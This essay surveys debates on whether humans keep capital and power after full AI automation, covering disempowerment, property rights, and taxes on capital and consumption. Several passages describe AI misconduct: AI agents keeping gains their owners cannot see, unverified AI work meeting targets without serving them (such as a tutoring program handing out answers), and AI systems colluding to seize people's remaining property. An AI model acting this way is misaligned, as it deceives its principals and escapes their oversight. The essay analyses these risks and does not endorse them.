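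Such machines would have to be trustworthy. In 2015, a programming contest asked for software that appeared to verify nuclear disarmament but secretly let one side cheat. The winning program could pass an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, which would let a country get credit for dismantling weapons it still had. AI might make this kind of cheating easier to detect or to hide.

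Assadi combines the three conditions into a lower bound:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination) × P(no strong defence),

where each probability assumes that the earlier conditions have failed. If each is 50 percent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 percent. To get the bound below 1 percent with equal probabilities, one would have to think each condition almost 80 percent likely to hold. The bound also assumes that an evolutionary future is unavoidable without any of them. If the strategy-stealing assumption were exactly true, continued competition could waste resources without changing whose values prevailed, so the bound would be too high.

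Strong defence is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to agree. Before ships could reach them, the Andamanese, hunter-gatherers on islands in the Indian Ocean, kept their way of life while farmers took over the continents. Distance might protect star systems in the same way. An attacker would have to send a large force across light years, while a defender could put a small part of its resources into weapons and wait. Sandberg adds that the defender could threaten to destroy everything before losing it, which would make the attack unprofitable. If this is right, slower owners could keep most of what they hold and use it as they like, even if their neighbours value only growth.

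Whether slower-growing owners could defend their resources depends on weapons that nobody has built. The most efficient structures for collecting a star's energy may be huge and unable to dodge, which would make them easy targets. An attacker might find a way to set off a chain reaction in a star, or even vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of space that would spread at close to the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Owners who threaten to destroy their own resources would also not deter an attacker who wants those resources destroyed. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that defence is easy and slower-growing owners keep everything, and a 20 percent chance that they lose everything. They would keep 80 percent on average, but that estimate depends on a guess about how easy defence is.

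Defence also protects only what an owner already has. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* notes that if star systems are easy to defend, their first owners could in principle keep them indefinitely. Easy defence therefore makes the initial race more important, and an agent that spends freely before claiming any systems may end up with little to defend. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests delaying widespread space settlement and restricting attempts to seize resources in space, which would give people time to decide how to divide them. Without an agreement to do this, as Assadi observes, people might have to give up consumption now for benefits far in the future, and it isn't clear that they would.

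## Whether human owners can keep their share

On Earth, courts and police do most of the work of protecting property, so a person can own part of a factory without being able to guard it. If that continues, people who own shares could live well off an automated economy without working in it, but people with neither shares nor wages would have no income. Suppose a household has $100,000 of shares in robot factories that earn 30 percent a year, compounded continuously. Each year it spends 5 percent of what the shares are worth and reinvests the rest of the return. At first it can spend only $5,000 a year, but after ten years it can spend about $61,000 a year, and after twenty about $740,000.

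Beren (2024), in *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, calls people in this position a "rentier class". They contribute little to production but receive most of the gains because they own the capital. Beren doubts that this would last, even if people owned everything at the start and nobody used violence. The household must be able to buy the right shares, and whoever runs the factories must pass on the profits. A government must also keep enforcing the household's claim even after it no longer needs the household.

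### Buying into the companies that grow

Most people would start with very little. According to Trammell and Patel, the richest 1 percent of American households owned 54 percent of household holdings of public shares in 2023, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. About half of that poorer half's wealth is real estate, mostly their own homes. A cheap house is a poor investment in automation because it has no use in a robot factory and most of its value isn't in the land. The price of the median American house would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana.

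Trammell and Patel are more worried that companies often grow fastest before they sell shares to the public. Much of an AI company's value lies in technology that outsiders can't inspect, and publishing the details could destroy that value. A large fund can investigate privately and pay accordingly, but small savers can't, so they offer less and the company has less reason to go public.

A stock market listing lets ordinary savers buy in, but it may come after much of the company's growth. Suppose a company grows from $15 billion to $1.5 trillion in private hands, then to $15 trillion after listing. An early investor's $1,000 becomes $1 million, while $1,000 invested at the listing becomes $10,000. Both investors earn the same return after the listing, but the later one has missed the hundredfold growth before it. Trammell and Patel say that companies go public to reach a larger pool of money,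 a reason that applies well to a business with enormous computing bills. They expect this reason to weaken if wealth becomes so concentrated that everyone else's savings would add little.

Savers can invest in some private companies indirectly, for instance by buying shares in Microsoft, which owns a stake in OpenAI. Trammell and Patel also suggest letting banks invest deposits more freely, and making it cheaper to go public or more expensive to stay private. These reforms seem sensible whatever happens to wages.

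Beren's historical example is the European aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Its capital was land, which earned lower returns than factories and railways. A landowner with a share of every new business would have kept up, but no such investment was for sale. Many industrialists started with a small loan and one factory and grew by reinvesting their profits, so outsiders had few chances to buy in.

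In the comments on *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, one reader objects that the heirs of the nobility are still very rich on average. Another replies that most of the old landowning class has disappeared and that we notice the survivors. The two points are compatible. A family that kept its estate while the economy grew twentyfold could remain comfortable but lose its importance. A similar outcome might be tolerable for humanity as a whole, as long as nobody took its property.

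### Managers who keep some of the gains

Owners can also lose part of their share to whoever uses their capital. Suppose people own two identical factories and rent them to independent AI agents. One agent can earn $100 a day with a factory and the other $300. If each pays $100 a day in rent, the second agent keeps $200 a day, which it can reinvest until it can buy its own factory. To prevent this, the owners would have to charge each agent exactly what the factory is worth to it. Beren argues that they couldn't, because in a technological revolution the agents would know far more than the owners about what the factory could earn.

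A commenter answers that the problem disappears if people can build AI that is both competitive and loyal. If people owned 90 percent of the capital and 90 percent of the agents worked only to enrich them, those agents would keep nothing for themselves. This is close to Christiano's argument about copying a rival's strategy, and it works only if owners can tell loyal agents from the rest.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* models what happens when they can't. AI does work more cheaply than people can check it, so firms use some of it unchecked. The amount of unverified activity that serves the wrong ends is

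X = (1 − τ)(1 − s)L,

where L is the amount of work AI agents do, s is the fraction people can verify, and τ, between 0 and 1, is how closely the agents follow human intentions. A teaching program that raises students' satisfaction by giving them the answers would add to X. It meets its target and uses real chips and electricity, but the students don't learn. The paper therefore subtracts X from the resources available for building capital:

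K̇ = Y − C − X − δK.

Here K̇ is the yearly change in capital, Y is output, C is human consumption and δK is wear.

Suppose output is 100, people consume 60, wear takes 15 and agents do 100 units of work. If people can verify 60 percent of the work and τ is 0.9, X is 4 and capital grows by 21. If the verified share falls to 20 percent and τ to 0.6, X rises to 32 and capital shrinks by 7, though measured output is still 100. Capital would then grow only if people consumed less. This is how the "Hollow Economy" mentioned earlier arises.

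The paper gives several reasons to expect less verification. Checking takes human time, while the amount of AI work can grow with the supply of computers. People learn to check work by doing it in junior jobs, which firms automate early. When experts correct an AI, they also produce data that trains its successor to work without them. Firms may turn to AI checkers, which get cheaper as computing power grows but can miss the same errors as the AI they check. Better monitoring tools, simulated practice for trainees and legal liability for hidden damage could keep X small.

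The mechanism is plausible, but we can't use the model to estimate how large the loss would be. It subtracts units of AI work directly from output, as if every misdirected task used up as much as it appeared to produce. But a useless report may waste only a few cents of electricity, while a badly planned power station can waste billions of dollars. Whether misdirected work counts as waste also depends on a moral judgement. The paper includes a parameter that is zero if AI is only a tool and one if we regard AI systems as our successors, whose consumption counts as much as ours.

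### Gradual disempowerment

An owner whose manager cheats can normally go to court. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that governments could drift away from human interests at the same time as companies do, without any AI seizing power. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well today, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
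2. People influence them through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, people lose this second kind of influence, and their deliberate choices count for less too.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful behaviour, AI pursues the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system make the others worse. A company can use its money to change the law, for example, and then use the law to make more money.
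6. People eventually can't direct resources or events, and in the extreme case can't feed or protect themselves.

Kulveit and colleagues call the early stages relative disempowerment, since people could still be getting richer, and the extreme case absolute disempowerment.

Taxes illustrate the second and third steps. A government funded by taxes on wages has a practical reason to keep its citizens healthy, educated and reasonably content. If it collects nearly all its revenue from automated companies, it loses almost none when people are sick or absent. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* makes a similar argument, and adds that AI would make those already in power more effective and harder to remove. Redistribution doesn't solve this problem, because people who live on government payments depend entirely on keeping control of the government.

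Trammell and Patel reply that people get power not only from being needed for production but also from being able to do damage, an ability that technology may spread widely. They compare the loss of economic power to the loss of physical work, which made people less fit until they started going to the gym. They also expect redistribution to become easier while democracy lasts, because the state will no longer need to reward hard work and voters will see inherited capital as less deserved.

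In a comment on their essay, Kulveit objects that a biological weapon threatens people much more than it threatens a government that runs on computers. If the threat did work, the government would have reason to keep its population small and closely watched. He seems right that such a threat is a bad foundation for democracy. The point about redistribution is stronger, but it assumes voters are still in charge.

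*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios of this kind for assuming that AI progress continues without interruption while people lose power. Voters might instead restrict AI early on, while they still have most of their influence. Competition between countries would put those that did so at a disadvantage, but they could still do it.

Governments also support many people who don't work. Pensioners receive a large share of public spending in rich countries, mainly because they vote. This counts against the idea that governments look after only productive people, though pensioners live among workers, soldiers and officials who expect to grow old themselves. Kulveit points out that AI could replace officials and soldiers at about the same time as workers, and we have no example of a state that needed none of these groups.

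### Whether property law would survive

Ben Thompson raises a more basic objection in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*. He finds it odd to imagine AI that can do everything yet stays under human control and obeys the property laws of 2025. He thinks a loss of control is more realistic. If people kept control, he would expect abundance to change how everyone thinks about property, and he asks whether it would matter who owned the robots once everybody had all the material goods they wanted.

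Zvi agrees in *Dos Capital* that the combination is unlikely. He lists what Trammell and Patel have to assume, including that people remain the main owners of capital and that others respect their claims forever, even to whole galaxies. He quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who compares relying on human property law to writing "I OWN YOU" on an index card and waving it at the sea.

One answer to Thompson is that very capable AI could itself make the law that stable, because courts and police could use obedient AI to protect property better than they do now. A commenter on Beren's post expects the most dangerous systems to come from the military and police, whose main job is to defend the existing order. This answer works only if the systems stay obedient, which is the point in dispute.

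Another answer is that AI systems might want property law for themselves. Zvi discusses a proposal by Guive Assadi to let AI systems own property, so that they have something to lose if the legal system collapses. Zvi thinks they would then end up with nearly all the capital, and might agree among themselves to take what people had left while still respecting each other's claims. Rich but politically weak groups have often lost their property this way. If people still held 1 percent of all capital, taking it would make the AI systems only about 1 percent richer, so even a small risk to their own property could deter them, though people with so little capital would also find it hard to resist.

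Trammell and Patel work out what would follow if property rights lasted, without claiming that they will. Thompson's objection therefore concerns how likely their scenario is, not their reasoning within it. His question about ownership is more troubling, because robots could produce enough for everyone and still leave people with no capital, wages or political power dependent on what the owners chose to give them. Zvi calls this charity but adds that it would be cheap. If output per person were a hundred times today's level, a 1 percent tax could give everyone today's average income.

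A reader of Zvi's post counters that property rights have rarely survived once large parts of the population had no stake in the existing order. If so, some redistribution might make owners safer.

### What different policies do to growth and concentration

The two owners from the discussion of saving have η = 1 and discount rates of 1 and 3 percent. If both now earn 30 percent, their wealth grows by 29 and 27 percent a year without any policy. The table is based on the assumptions that the government pays out the revenue, people spend it, and the inheritance tax doesn't change how much owners save.

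| Policy | Yearly growth of the patient owner's wealth | Lead over the other owner |
|---|---|---|
| None | 29% | 2 points |
| 20 percent tax on all income from capital | 23% | 2 points |
| Yearly tax of 2 percent of wealth, on the patient owner only | 27% | none |
| Flat tax on consumption | 29% | 2 points |
| 90 percent inheritance tax on everyone every 50 years | 24.4% on average | 2 points |
| Minimum spending of 3 percent of wealth a year | 27% | none |

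A flat capital tax slows the growth of everyone's wealth but doesn't stop the patient owner from pulling ahead. Trammell and Patel therefore want a progressive tax, which takes a larger share from larger fortunes. They admit that it would do much more damage than today's capital taxes, because saving would determine the growth rate. With the 20 percent tax in the table, the patient owner's wealth after 50 years is a twentieth of what it would have been. A high rate can also reduce government revenue in the long run. A 5 percent tax at first raises a quarter as much as the 20 percent tax, but the capital it taxes grows faster, and after about 31 years it raises more each year.

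A flat consumption tax avoids this. Suppose the government takes a third of everything people spend. An owner with $100 can buy $67 of goods now, or invest the money at 30 percent and buy $87 of goods next year. Waiting still pays 30 percent, so the tax gives no reason to save less. The government has to keep the rate constant, though, or rich people will put off spending until the rate is lower. If the government pays the revenue out equally, poor people can consume more, but capital still ends up with the most patient savers, and an owner who reinvests everything pays no tax. Growiec and colleagues report Korinek and Lockwood's related result that consumption taxes may fail once AI uses much of the economy's output for purposes other than human consumption.

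Zvi and the economist Tom Holden are more willing than Trammell and Patel to accept unequal wealth. Holden, whose objection Zvi describes, argues that only differences in consumption matter. Zvi mostly agrees, but thinks people are often right to fear large fortunes because they bring political power, which a consumption tax does not change.

Inheritance taxes may discourage saving less than other taxes on capital, because people care less about their heirs' consumption than their own and about half of what they leave is money they would have spent if they had lived longer. Trammell and Patel suggest taxing large inheritances and subsidizing small ones, perhaps with a payment to every newborn child. Zvi objects that the very rich may stop dying. If each owner lived for 500 years, the tax in the table would reduce annual growth by less than half a percentage point, and AIs that own capital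 might never pay it.

A minimum spending rule closes the gap between the two owners as effectively as the wealth tax, but the patient owner consumes the money instead of paying it in tax. The rule limits the largest fortunes without directly helping anyone else. Owners could also pass off investments as spending, for instance by funding research, and Zvi expects others to waste resources on an enormous scale to comply. Trammell and Patel suggest that poor people might need the opposite rule, a limit on how fast they can spend capital that they could never earn back.

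Universal basic capital would give everyone an equal claim on capital income. One proposal, by the economist Mark Garman, would make large companies transfer some of their shares to a public fund. Growiec and colleagues find that, among the policies they compare, only universal basic capital changes who owns the capital and not just who receives the income. If people can sell their claims, ownership will become concentrated again.

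The fund also has to save. Suppose it owns a fifth of the world's capital, which Davidson estimates at $400 trillion, and other owners' wealth grows by 27 percent a year. If the fund earns 30 percent a year and pays out 3 percent of its value, it keeps its share. Eight billion people would get $300 each in the first year and about $66,000 a year after 20 years. If voters demanded 10 percent, the first payment would be $1,000, but the fund's share would fall below 6 percent within 20 years. A fund that reinvests as much as private owners needn't slow growth, unless companies invest less because they expect further transfers.

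Universal basic income pays everyone the same amount and leaves ownership unchanged. Its effect on growth depends on which tax funds it. The payment has to rise with the economy. A payment of $12,000 is a fifth of an average income of $60,000, but after 20 years of 20 percent growth it would be less than 0.4 percent of the average. Growiec and colleagues expect owners of capital to lobby for slower increases. They also warn against relying on a tax on AI use, because AI software's share of income tends to zero in their model.

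### How quickly capital can leave

A tax on capital works only where there is capital. Suppose an investor has one unit of capital in each of two countries. One country raises its tax, and the investor then reinvests all returns in the other. At a return of r a year, the investor's total after t years is 2(1 + r)^t. The high-tax country still has one unit, so the other has 2(1 + r)^t − 1, which is twice as much when (1 + r)^t = 1.5.

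| Yearly return | Time until the low-tax country has twice as much |
|---|---|
| 5% | 8 years |
| 30% | 19 months |
| 100% | 7 months |

At a 100 percent return, the low-tax country has three times as much capital as the other by the end of the first year, even though no machines have been moved. Fast depreciation has a similar effect. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI chips lose 30 percent of their value a year. If the owner replaces them only in the low-tax country, that country has twice as much capital as the other after one year, even at a 5 percent return.

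Full automation would also let robot factories operate where there are no skilled workers, and perhaps in international waters or space. Today a tax haven's economy stays small because it has few people, so large countries can threaten it. In 2010, the United States made Swiss banks give up much of their secrecy by threatening a 30 percent tax on payments from America to them. A haven that attracted enough robots might outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

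Trammell and Patel hope that AI will help governments monitor each other and keep their promises, but they don't sound confident. Zvi thinks the major powers could impose such a tax on Earth if they wanted to, by restricting capital movements and pressuring weaker countries, but he doubts that anyone could collect it from a distant galaxy. Some taxes are harder to escape. A land tax is one, because land can't move. Garman's proposal is another, because it would base companies' contributions on their sales in a country, wherever their factories are. The Plan A proposal would require companies to buy permits before building robots or computing capacity, and the revenue would be shared among citizens.

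### Albrecht's objections

Even a worldwide capital tax can reduce saving. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Albrecht 2026) argues that if people will save only for a certain after-tax return, the tax eventually falls on workers. Suppose savers require 4 percent. With a 20 percent tax on capital income, machines have to earn 5 percent before tax, so firms use fewer of them and workers produce less. In a standard Cobb-Douglas model with a one-third capital share and no depreciation, the capital stock eventually falls by 28 percent and wages by 11 percent. If output was 100 before the tax, workers' income falls from 66.7 to 59.6. The tax raises only 6, so workers would be slightly worse off even if they received all of it.

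This objection to taxing capital heavily is serious while wages still matter, but weaker after full automation. In the AK model, technology fixes what a machine earns before tax, so owners can't make up for the tax by using fewer machines, and there are no wages to cut. The tax slows growth instead. Zvi complains that Albrecht analyses a world with useful workers when Trammell and Patel ask about one without them. Albrecht chose that world because he expects the transition to last for decades.

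He also doubts that labour's share will ever reach zero. That would require machines to be perfect substitutes for people, or capital to keep earning more than savers require no matter how much of it accumulates. Rapid progress makes the second condition harder to meet, because each new generation of machines makes the last one obsolete. If machines lose 30 percent of their value a year and savers require a 3 percent return, capital has to earn at least 33 percent a year forever. With machines losing value that fast, the AK economy that grew 45 percent a year in the earlier table would grow only 20 percent a year.

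Obsolescence is only partly a loss to the economy, though. An old chip loses value because the same money now buys a better one, so investors also get more for each dollar they reinvest. Albrecht has a stronger argument that land, energy or something else could eventually lower the return on capital. Capital's share of income might then stop rising at 70 or 80 percent, which would leave governments with wages to tax and workers with labor worth withholding.
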